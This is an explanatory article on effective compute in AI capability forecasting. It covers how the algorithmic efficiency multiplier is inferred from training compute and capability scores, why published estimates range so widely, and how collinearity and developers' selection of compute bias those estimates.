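# Effective compute as a partly unobservable variable in AI capability forecasting

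## What effective compute is and which parts of it can be observed

Effective compute is a measure that AI forecasters use to combine the computation used to train a model with the improvements in algorithms and data that make each unit of computation more productive. It is the amount of physical computation multiplied by an efficiency factor. Someone with access to the developer's records could count the computation, but analysts usually infer the efficiency factor from the capabilities of finished models. Forecasters then use effective compute to predict the capabilities of future models, so their predictions depend heavily on how that factor was estimated.

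Training compute, F, is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A capability score, C, is any number that ranks models by what they can do. A familiar example is the percentage of questions a model gets right on one benchmark. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Another score is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

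What ties F to C is a scaling relation. If developers keep the method fixed and only train with more compute, capability rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

C = a + k ln F

Here a is a constant and k is the compute slope, the gain in score per unit of the natural logarithm of F. Multiplying compute by a given factor therefore adds about the same number of points at any starting level. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the slope at roughly 6.5 ECI points, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points and a tenfold increase adds about 15. The figure comes from a regression across existing models, whose methods differ, so it only approximates the slope with the method held fixed. ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon are better candidates for a straight-line fit than percentage scores, which cannot exceed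 100 and so must flatten near the top.

### Two parallel lines

Anson Ho, in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, illustrates effective compute with two lines on a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. Models trained with a fixed reference method, such as a language model design from some chosen year, lie on one rising line. Models trained with a better method, such as one with a new way of encoding word positions or filtering the training text, lie on a second line with the same slope, further to the left.

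The horizontal gap between the lines is the efficiency multiplier, A: how many times more training compute the reference method would need to match the newer method's performance. Read the picture sideways and the new method reaches an old score with 1/A of the compute. Read it upwards and the same compute buys k ln A more points. Effective compute is then A × F, and the scaling relation becomes

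C = a + k ln(A × F) = a + k ln F + k ln A

Suppose a developer trained last year's model on 10²⁵ FLOP with the reference method. This year's model uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and better algorithms and data make each operation three times as effective. Training compute has grown 4-fold and efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute has grown 12-fold, to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is the amount of compute the developer would have needed to train an equally good model with last year's method, not the number of operations actually performed.

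At a slope of 6.5, the 12-fold increase in effective compute adds about 16 ECI points, 9 from compute and 7 from efficiency, but does not make the new model 12 times as capable. On this account, only the product of compute and efficiency matters, so the developer would have gained the same 16 points by using 12 times the compute with the old method, or by doubling the compute and making the method six times as efficient. The choice of reference method sets the unit. Using this year's method as the reference instead would divide both effective-compute figures by three and leave their ratio at 12.

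The numbers in the example are close to real estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite 4- to 5-fold annual growth in training compute since 2010. For efficiency, they list one estimate of 3-fold growth a year for the initial training stage and another of 10-fold for the whole training process.

The multiplier has several names, including "compute efficiency gain" and "algorithmic efficiency", and its growth over time is usually called algorithmic progress. That term is a little misleading because algorithmic progress, as usually measured, includes better training data as well as better algorithms. Ho suspects that data accounts for most of the progress.

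### Where the idea came from

The earliest well-known study of the multiplier measured it directly. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) chose the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as their fixed level of performance, though they could have chosen many others. They trained later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to reach that level. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.

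That measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an already achieved capability falls. Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute in the opposite direction, by imagining that somebody had scaled up the models of 2012 until they reached the capabilities of 2018, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". Nobody has run that experiment, and for most capabilities nobody could afford to. So they multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold gain in efficiency on the AlexNet task over the same years. This gave a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute, and they called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

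They also thought the 25 was probably too low. A design that achieves something for the first time may have enormously reduced the compute needed, but there is no older system at the same level to compare it with. They had first considered a definition based on what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a great deal of compute, but dropped it because it was "unobservable". The definition they kept is easier to reason about, though it also describes training runs that never took place.

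Forecasters soon adopted the idea. In a 2023 model, Epoch AI projected "physical FLOP" from spending and hardware trends, then multiplied it by a projected efficiency factor to get "effective FLOP". It compared the result with a guess at how much transformative AI (AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution) would require. Epoch AI based the rate of efficiency growth on computer vision and adjusted it using a poll of its own staff.

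### Counted, estimated, inferred

To estimate A in the usual way, an analyst needs a release date, a capability score and a training-compute figure for each of many models, and these three inputs differ in reliability.

Release dates are public, although they trail the training run by some months. Scores are also observable because anyone with access to a model can test it. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new ECI record of 174. This number is a noisy statistical summary of test results, and calculating it requires no knowledge of how Anthropic trained the model.

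Training compute is harder. Some developers, mostly of open models, state the figure or publish enough to work it out. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of notable models, sets out two main methods. One counts operations from the design: for a standard language model, six times the number of parameters times the number of training examples (for text, tokens, which are words or pieces of words), times the number of passes over the data. The other works from hardware. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Such a chip can perform 125 × 10¹² operations a second at its peak, and in practice a training run might achieve 30% of that, so

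2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The 30% is an assumption, but large runs typically fall between 30% and 50%, so it can't introduce much error. Estimates require larger assumptions when developers disclose less. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if its 90% confidence interval is within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is "speculative" because it relies on secondhand reporting.

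With the score and the slope fixed, an analyst who overestimates F by some factor underestimates A by the same factor. If efficiency triples every year, a 31-fold error in one model's compute shifts its estimated efficiency by about three years of progress. Errors across many models may partly cancel if they are independent, but not if the analyst has misjudged a whole group of closed models in the same direction.

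A third way to estimate compute uses benchmark scores. When a model's hardware and design are both secret, Epoch AI sometimes fits curves of benchmark score against compute for models with known figures, then estimates the compute that would explain the secret model's scores. This method assumes that the secret model is about as efficient as the others, so anyone who used the resulting figure to measure the model's efficiency would only recover that assumption. In its documentation, Epoch AI therefore tells users to leave such figures out of any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute.

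Training-compute figures are often missing. Of the 70 notable base models released in 2023, only 44 had a known training-compute value, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The first model in that dataset with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Closed developers occasionally disclose a bound. After the academic Ethan Mollick wrote about Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic told him that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a note that Simon Willison reproduces on his blog. Outsiders can also sometimes rank two models by training compute. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on large amounts of text. If so, GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.5 must be attributed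 entirely to A.

There appears to be no public figure for the training compute of the closed frontier models of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce and would like AI companies to publish new figures. Newer public estimates cover companies rather than individual models. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing capacity that five large developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models), but a company's total does not show how much went into any one model.

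*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, describes OpenAI's recent release of internal perplexity measurements, which record how well each model predicts text before any post-training (lower is better). GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, despite being almost three years apart. The exception between them is GPT-4.5, a larger model that scores about as well as the later GPT-5.5. Otherwise, scores did not improve again until GPT-5.3. These measurements are a useful addition to the observed scores, but they leave out post-training and do not compare cleanly between model families. They also provide another value of C but no value of F.

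Even if a developer disclosed everything, analysts would still have to decide which operations to count in F. Epoch AI counts the initial training, including that of any earlier model used as a component, and records later fine-tuning separately. It excludes failed runs and experiments, although Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to account for. Ho cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. That implies an efficiency gain of about thirty times, but DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of capability but does not make a higher level possible, and Ho concedes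 that the definition of effective compute partly breaks down in this case.

That leaves the multiplier, which in the usual method nobody observes. Analysts obtain it by subtraction. They take the gain in capability between two models, work out how much of it the growth in training compute should have produced, and credit the rest, the residual, to efficiency:

ln(A₂/A₁) = (C₂ − C₁)/k − ln(F₂/F₁)

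Economists have long done the same with national output. They subtract the growth that added labour and capital can explain and call the remainder, known as the Solow residual, growth in total factor productivity. Cunningham and colleagues draw this comparison explicitly. In both cases, the remainder includes real improvement and every error in the other terms. In the earlier example, a 16-point gain implied a 3-fold rise in efficiency. If training compute had in fact grown 8-fold instead of 4-fold, the rise would be only 1.5-fold. If compute grew 4-fold but the slope were 5 points instead of 6.5, the rise would be more than 6-fold.

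A forecaster who derives A from past capability scores and then uses it to predict future ones may be reasoning in a circle. A may also not be a single number. The picture of parallel lines assumes that a better method saves the same factor at every size of training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented figures to illustrate a design change that is worth 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4-fold at 10²⁵.

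## How the efficiency multiplier is estimated from capability data

Analysts have used three substitutes for the training runs that would measure A directly. The first is to wait for newer models to match an old score and see how much less compute they needed. The second is to fit a single equation to hundreds of models, with a term that lets efficiency grow over time. The third is to measure how performance changes with compute in a family of models that one developer trained in the same way, apply that slope to other developers' models, and count any improvement not explained by compute as progress. The estimates range from under 3-fold to several hundred-fold a year, sometimes within one paper.

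### Fixed threshold

The simplest procedure needs no theory of how compute produces capability. The analyst picks a level of performance, say 60% on some benchmark, and lists every model that has reached it, in order of release. From that list the analyst keeps the earliest model and then each later one that needed less training compute than any before it. For these record-holders, the logarithm of compute plotted against release date should fall in a roughly straight line:

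ln F_min = c − g t

The analyst fits the line ln F_min(t) = c − gt, where F_min is the smallest training compute that has reached a given capability level by date t (in years), c is a constant and g is the fitted rate of decline. The efficiency multiplier A then grows by a factor of e^g a year. If F_min fell from 10²⁴ FLOP in one January to 2 × 10²³ FLOP the next, efficiency grew 5-fold. This is catch-up progress, which Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers. They retrained the models themselves, whereas analysts of large language models have to rely on the models that developers have released.

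In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho illustrates the method by comparing GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. The two took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Ho converts the gap in scores into compute using a curve of MMLU score against compute for OpenAI's GPT models without reasoning training. The curve indicates how much compute the older approach would have needed to match the newer score. This gives an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, which compounds to between 30-fold and several thousand-fold over about five years.

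The comparison also counts gains from extra computation at the time of answering as gains in training efficiency. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason step by step before answering, which the models on the curve do not do, so some of its advantage comes from that extra computation.

Estimates based on few data points and short intervals can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that 5-fold saving as a monthly trend gives 5¹², or about 244 million-fold a year. The same saving between two models released four years apart would be 1.5-fold a year. Ho doubts that the GPT-5 figure reflects real progress in methods. A difference in efficiency between the two companies at the same moment would be enough to produce it.

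Fitting a line to several models can still give unreliable estimates. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) applied this procedure at a dozen levels of an index that averages ten benchmarks and found a median rate of 16-fold a year. However, at an index score of 45, six record-holders released within seven months gave a rate of nearly 30,000-fold a year, while at a score of 50, the only two record-holders, released five weeks apart, gave a rate of 2-fold. Taking the median reduces the effect of such outliers but doesn't make up for the shortage of models.

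### Augmented scaling law

The fixed-threshold method uses only the few models that set records. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to use all the models. They applied to text a method that Erdil and Besiroglu had developed two years earlier for image classifiers, where the compute needed for a given accuracy was found to halve about every nine months. The 2024 paper covers only pretraining and its data end in 2023, so its estimate is now historical, but later analyses of AI progress have relied heavily on its central figure of about 3-fold efficiency growth a year.

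The starting point is a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + G/N^α + H/D^β

L is the model's loss, a measure of its average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. They shrink as N and D grow, at rates that depend on the exponents α and β. G and H are constants.

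Nothing in that equation depends on the date. To bring in progress, the 2024 paper replaces N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with a model's publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × exp(p(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(q(Y − Y₀))

A later model thus behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has, with p and q as the yearly growth rates of that bonus. Substituting these into the scaling law gives the equation to fit:

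L = E + (G/N^α) × exp(−αp(Y − Y₀)) + (H/D^β) × exp(−βq(Y − Y₀))

Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff. Dividing the second by the first leaves the efficiency multiplier:

A = exp((p + q)(Y − Y₀))

The efficiency multiplier A doubles every ln 2/(p + q) years. The fit measures how much lower later models' loss is than their size and data would predict, then converts that difference into the extra size and data that would have had the same effect.

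Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 models from around 200 papers and tested 25 themselves. The scores came from three long-used text datasets, two drawn from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank. About 231 models had a usable score, a date, a parameter count and a dataset size. Because models from the same paper tend to share methods, they included at most three from each paper in the main analysis, which removed about 50 more.

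They compared around 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred version has separate constants G and H for each collection of text, but the same exponents and growth rates for all of them. It sets E to zero because the data hardly constrain its value. Its predictions accounted for about 91% of the variance in the held-out results.

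In this version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year (1.8- to 6.3-fold). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year and credits it to a 2024 study. That range is almost certainly taken from this interval.

The interval assumes that the preferred equation is the right one. Pooling the ten best versions of the equation moved the median only to 7.8 months but widened the range to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, which corresponds to gains of 256-fold down to 1.6-fold a year. In the appendix to his Epoch AI essay, Ho keeps the central estimate of 3-fold but gives a wider 95% interval of 1.5- to 64-fold, which he attributes to an updated dataset.

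Two further results from the paper show how little the data can settle. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000, but the dataset contains no direct saving of even 10,000-fold. The researchers also dropped every transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) to see how fast older designs had improved. The central estimate of the halving time barely changed, at 8.8 months, but the interval ran from minus 30.6 to plus 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that efficiency was falling, so they couldn't be sure from that half of the data whether efficiency had risen or fallen.

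The equation also gives every model of the same date the same efficiency, no matter who trained it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped that assumption. Their regression covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU:

log-odds of score = constant + β log₁₀ F + period effect + developer effect + remainder

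The log-odds are the logarithm of score / (1 − score), which avoids the flattening of percentages near 100. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect captures one company's consistent advantage over the rest.

A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Between the earliest period, centred on early 2023, and the latest, centred on late 2024, shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. This implies a period effect of about 0.69, because 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5. Over the 1.6 years between the midpoints of the two periods, the 7.5-fold gain averages roughly 3.5-fold a year. The same method gave an 11-fold gain, or about 4.4-fold a year, on a benchmark of competition mathematics.

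Individual models vary widely in efficiency. After controlling for compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. That gap is several times the shared progress over the whole period. An analyst who follows average models is therefore unlikely to find the same trend as one who follows only the most efficient.

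### Fixed slope

Both older approaches have trouble when benchmarks become outdated. A test that distinguishes between 2021 models is too easy for 2025 models, and nearly every older model would have scored zero on the harder test that replaces it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale, which it then uses to estimate A. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

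The stitching assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(s × (C − d))

C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the benchmark's steepness, which is high when the questions are all about equally hard. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the steepness is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model half a unit below it scores 27%.

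A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models, each tested on at least four benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmark can still be placed on the same scale if other models were tested on both of their benchmarks, just as two chess players who have never met can be ranked through common opponents. The units are arbitrary, since stretching or shifting every number need not change any predicted score, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark, to 0 and its steepness to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

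Neither release dates nor training compute enter this calculation. That is a real advantage, because the scores can't have absorbed an assumption about how compute works. The assumption comes in the next step, which is the scaling relation from the previous section with a separate intercept for each model:

C = k ln F + b

The intercept b is the capability that compute does not account for, and Ho and colleagues treat it as a measure of the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To calculate b, they need the slope k, which they estimate from three generations of LLaMA, Meta's openly released models. Each generation contributes four models of different sizes that share a training recipe, so differences within a generation should come from compute alone. The average slope is 0.168, so doubling compute adds about 0.12 units of capability.

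With k settled, b is a subtraction: take each model's capability and remove 0.168 × ln F. The researchers did this for models that were the most capable at the time of their release. They left out distilled models. Among those that remained, b rose by 0.297 units a year. To express that as compute, they asked how much F would have to grow to produce the same gain with no change of method:

exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ exp(1.77) ≈ 6

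So the efficiency multiplier grows about 6-fold a year. The average hides a large disagreement among the three LLaMA generations, each of which gives a different answer when its slope is applied to all the models:

| Generation used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Growth of A per year, most capable models (95% interval) | Growth of A per year, highest b (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) | 8× (6–10×) |
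| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) | 4× (3–6×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) | 30× (20–40×) |

A smaller k raises the estimate in two ways. Compute explains less of the capability gain, which leaves more for b. Each unit of b is also equivalent to more compute, because a shallower slope means that F must grow by a larger factor to produce the same gain through scaling alone. Both effects appear in the residual formula, in which the growth in ln A equals the gain in C divided by k, minus the growth in ln F.

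The rises in b for the three generations fit a gain of about 0.6 capability units a year while compute grew about 5.5-fold (ln 5.5 ≈ 1.7). At the LLaMA 2 slope, the formula gives 0.6/0.20 − 1.7 = 1.3, and e^1.3 is about 4. At the LLaMA 3.1 slope, it gives 0.6/0.12 − 1.7 = 3.3, and e^3.3 is about 27. The published figure is 20. Rounding can account for much of the difference, because a k of 0.124, which also rounds to 0.12, would give 23. A slope fitted to four models is a weak basis for an estimate this sensitive to the third decimal place of k.

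The intervals in the table don't include this uncertainty either. They reflect only the scatter of b around its trend and treat each k as exact. The paper's overall range of 1- to 50-fold comes from setting the three intervals side by side. The paper describes the LLaMA 3.1 slope as suspicious and unexplained, but keeps it because there was no strong reason to exclude it.

The last column of the table tracks the models with the highest b at each date, which the paper calls the frontier of "algorithmic quality", instead of those with the highest capability. For these models, the central estimate is about 9-fold a year, with a range of 3- to 40-fold. At the average slope, 9-fold corresponds to a rise in b of about 0.37 units a year instead of 0.297.

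A developer can reach the top of the capability ranking by using a great deal of compute with an ordinary method, which produces a model with a high C but an unremarkable b. The quality frontier excludes such models and includes smaller ones that do unusually well for their compute. At any one date, the frontier's b must be at least as high as that of the most capable model. A higher b at each date does not by itself imply faster growth, so the difference between 6-fold and 9-fold growth means that the gap between the two groups widened over the period. Part of that widening could be error, since a model whose training compute analysts have underestimated will have too high a b and may enter the quality frontier by mistake.

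In one alternative estimate, Ho and colleagues fitted the slope k to every model with a compute figure, whatever its training recipe. This provides far more data, but it attributes to compute the gains from methods that improved over the same period, so they expected the slope to be too high. The resulting slope was 0.22, and estimated efficiency growth fell to 2.7-fold a year for the most capable models and 3.5-fold for the quality frontier. The slope of 6.5 ECI points used earlier is probably too high for the same reason.

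Another estimate came from an ordinary regression of capability on ln F and release date together, which gave 20-fold a year with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. Its coefficients imply a k of about 0.12. Adding the release date nearly halved the slope and multiplied the estimate several times. Because compute and methods improved together over these years, a regression can attribute more of the progress to one and less to the other with little loss of fit.

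The researchers also repeated the fixed-threshold procedure with bands of capability 0.3 units wide. The median efficiency gain across ten bands was about 10-fold a year, but the band from 1.2 to 1.5 yielded 400-fold, while the overlapping band from 1.4 to 1.7 yielded 10-fold. They then compared models with nearly equal training compute and found a median capability gain of 0.4 units a year, equivalent to about 11-fold at a slope of 0.168. Both medians are fairly close to the 6- and 9-fold results, which the researchers find somewhat reassuring, but they consider the direct comparisons less reliable because so few models qualify for each one.

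### Current estimates

In a February 2026 literature review for Epoch AI, Ho found published error bars that ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80% credible interval of 2 to 50. He arrived at this number by judgement and warns that it might be different on another day. It is higher than most estimates for initial training, partly because it is meant to include post-training, where public compute figures are too scarce for anyone to fit a trend. The review also lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of 3-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40.

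*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates near 3-fold a year: the 8-month halving time from the 2024 paper, a guess of about 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a rate of about 3-fold from Gundlach and colleagues. The 2024 figure concerns the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, whereas Gundlach and colleagues derived theirs from the falling price of running open models. Those two quantities could easily change at different rates, so the closeness of the two estimates is weak evidence for either.

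New estimates have been slow to appear. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work, has no article between Ho's essay and September 2026 that announces a new rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) takes its rates of efficiency growth from earlier studies. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments might restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. Over three years, the low end of that range compounds to 27-fold and the high end to 216,000-fold.

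None of the datasets behind these figures includes a model released in 2026. In the table below, the annual rates for Mertens and colleagues are converted from their total over the whole period, and those for the 2024 paper from its halving times.

| Estimate | Data | Measure | Growth of A per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | About 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Compute for a given text-prediction loss, initial training only | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%); 1.5–64× with updated data |
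| Scher (2025) | Models of 2023–2025, index of ten benchmarks | Least compute to reach a fixed score | 16× (median); 20× (overall guess) | 2–200× (80%, overall guess) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main result | 179 models, 38 benchmarks; k from LLaMA | Rise in b among the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× across LLaMA generations |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), quality frontier | Same | Rise in the highest b | 9× | 3–40× across LLaMA generations |
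| Ho and colleagues (2025), pooled slope | Same scores; k from all models with compute figures | Rise in b among the most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), regression | Same scores | Capability against compute and date together | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct comparison | Same scores, in narrow bands | Least compute to reach a band | 10× (median) | 2–400× across bands |
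| Whitfill and colleagues (2025), as listed by Epoch AI | Existing models | Statistical model, mostly initial training | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | Progress shared by all developers | About 3.5× | 3.5× on MMLU-Pro, 4.4× on competition mathematics |
| Ho's best guess (2026), for Epoch AI | Review of earlier estimates | Judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

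## Why the data alone cannot separate algorithms from compute, and what experiments add

Estimates of the efficiency multiplier differ so widely partly because developers increased training compute and improved their methods during the same years. When compute and release date are collinear, meaning that they move together, many ways of dividing the credit between compute and methods fit the capability scores about equally well.

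Suppose the best ECI score rises by 15 points a year while training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which adds 1.5 to its natural logarithm. With a compute slope of k, the residual formula gives

yearly growth in ln A = 15/k − 1.5

A slope of 8 implies that efficiency grows about 1.5-fold a year, a slope of 5 implies 4.5-fold, and a slope of 3 implies 33-fold. All three reproduce the same gain of 15 points a year. If every model lay exactly on the trend, data on more models would not help an analyst choose among the three slopes.

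Real models scatter around the trend because some developers train small models and others train large ones in the same year. A regression that includes both compute and release date estimates k from the differences between models released at the same time, so its estimate of progress over a decade depends on those differences. If each year's larger models score only slightly higher than the smaller ones, the estimated slope is shallow and the regression attributes most of the long-run gain to better methods.

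Data from hundreds of models still fit several explanations. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues tested three versions of their augmented scaling law in which the exponents could vary, for instance over time. Better methods could then make loss fall more steeply with scale, instead of giving every model of the same date the same gain. These versions typically explained between 88% and 91% of the variance in held-out results, compared with about 91% for their preferred version. In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated gains from better use of data to better use of parameters, though the combined rate was more stable.

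Ho also points out that such data contain few counterfactuals. For example, they don't show how capable GPT-4 would have been if OpenAI had scaled it up tenfold with the techniques of the time. That kind of comparison would reveal k directly.

### Developers choose compute knowing their own methods

Comparing models of the same date gives the right slope only if the larger models don't, on average, use better algorithms than the smaller ones. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that there is little reason to expect this. He points out that the 2024 study assumes efficiency depends only on the date. Taken literally, this would mean that in 2025 Anthropic could not have had better algorithms than xAI, or xAI better ones than a university.

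Whitfill relaxes the assumption by adding one term, ε, for how much better or worse a model's developer uses its data than is typical at that date. The effective size of the dataset becomes

D_eff = D × exp(q(Y − Y₀) + ε)

where q is still the yearly growth rate that all developers share. To keep the algebra short, he supposes that the model is so large that its size no longer limits it, and that enough data would bring its loss to zero. Taking logarithms of the scaling law then leaves

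ln L = ln H − β ln D − βq(Y − Y₀) − βε

An analyst who knows the loss, the dataset size and the date can fit every term except the last. The analyst recovers q by dividing the coefficient on the date, βq, by the coefficient on ln D, β. This works if ε is unrelated to D. But developers test their methods in small experiments before deciding how large a training run to pay for, so they choose D with some knowledge of ε.

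The resulting error can make the estimate of algorithmic progress too high or too low. If the developers with the best methods also use the largest datasets, the regression attributes part of the methods' effect to data, so it overestimates β and underestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill finds this plausible because a company that is good at collecting and preparing data probably has good algorithms too.

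On the other hand, a company with better methods may need less data. In Whitfill's hypothetical example, Anthropic could release the leading model with a modest dataset, while xAI needed a massive one. If Anthropic only cared about being ahead, it would have no reason to use more. The largest models would then tend to be the least efficient, so data would seem less useful than it is and algorithmic progress would seem faster than it is. GPT-5 may be a real example, since Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Whitfill doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger across the industry.

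His derivation also shows how the error spreads. Let g be the yearly growth in ln D, and let r be the amount by which ε tends to rise for each extra unit of ln D among models of the same date. With enough data, the regression returns

estimated β = β(1 + r)

estimated date coefficient = β(q − rg)

estimated rate of progress = (q − rg)/(1 + r)

When r is positive, the date coefficient is too small and the exponent is too large, so both errors lower the estimated rate. When r is negative, both raise it. (The formula requires r to be above −1, since at that point the weaker methods behind larger datasets would cancel the whole benefit of the extra data.)

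The regression still predicts the overall trend correctly. Its predicted yearly fall in ln L is the estimated β times g, plus the date coefficient. The terms containing r cancel, leaving β(g + q), which is the true value. A model of this kind can therefore fit the history of AI progress very well and still be badly wrong about how much of that progress came from algorithms and how much from compute.

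Whitfill ran a simulation to see how large the error might be. He took the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, set true progress at 45% a year, about half the rate that study found for data, and gave each model a random ε. He tested a range of correlations between ε and ln D, running the simulation 1,000 times for each. The regression estimated progress at only 16.5% a year when the correlation was +0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5.

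These percentages are continuous growth rates. As yearly multiples, the true growth in data efficiency was 1.6-fold, and the regression's estimates were 1.2-fold and 2.5-fold. These results correspond to an r of roughly 0.25 or −0.25 in the formula. In the positive case, a developer with ten times as much data as its contemporaries would also have methods that made its data about 1.8 times as effective. Such differences between companies would hardly be surprising, though Whitfill had to assume how widely methods vary and warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously.

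### Is algorithmic progress overstated ninefold?

Whitfill also compares two estimates of β. Hoffmann and colleagues and a later re-analysis of their work put it at about 0.37, using experiments that held the algorithms fixed, so selection could not bias the estimate. The 2024 study put it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a value nine times too small would overstate the rate ninefold. Correcting the study's headline result for this would reduce efficiency growth from 2.7-fold to about 1.1-fold a year and lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

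Whitfill calls this only a first-pass argument and says the two results could differ for many reasons besides selection. He notes that Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the language models in their dataset. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The ninefold figure is probably weaker than that. Hoffmann and colleagues included the irreducible loss E, so their exponent describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove. The 2024 study's preferred equation sets E to zero, so its exponent describes the whole loss.

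Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible. With a β of 0.37, doubling the data cuts the remaining 0.3 to 0.23, and the total falls to 1.93. An analyst who assumed that E was zero would see a fall of just over 3% and infer an exponent of 0.05, close to the study's figure, even with no selection. Setting E to zero shrinks the date coefficient by about the same proportion as the exponent, so the ratio between the two barely changes. This fits the study's finding that leaving out E made no practical difference to the estimated doubling times.

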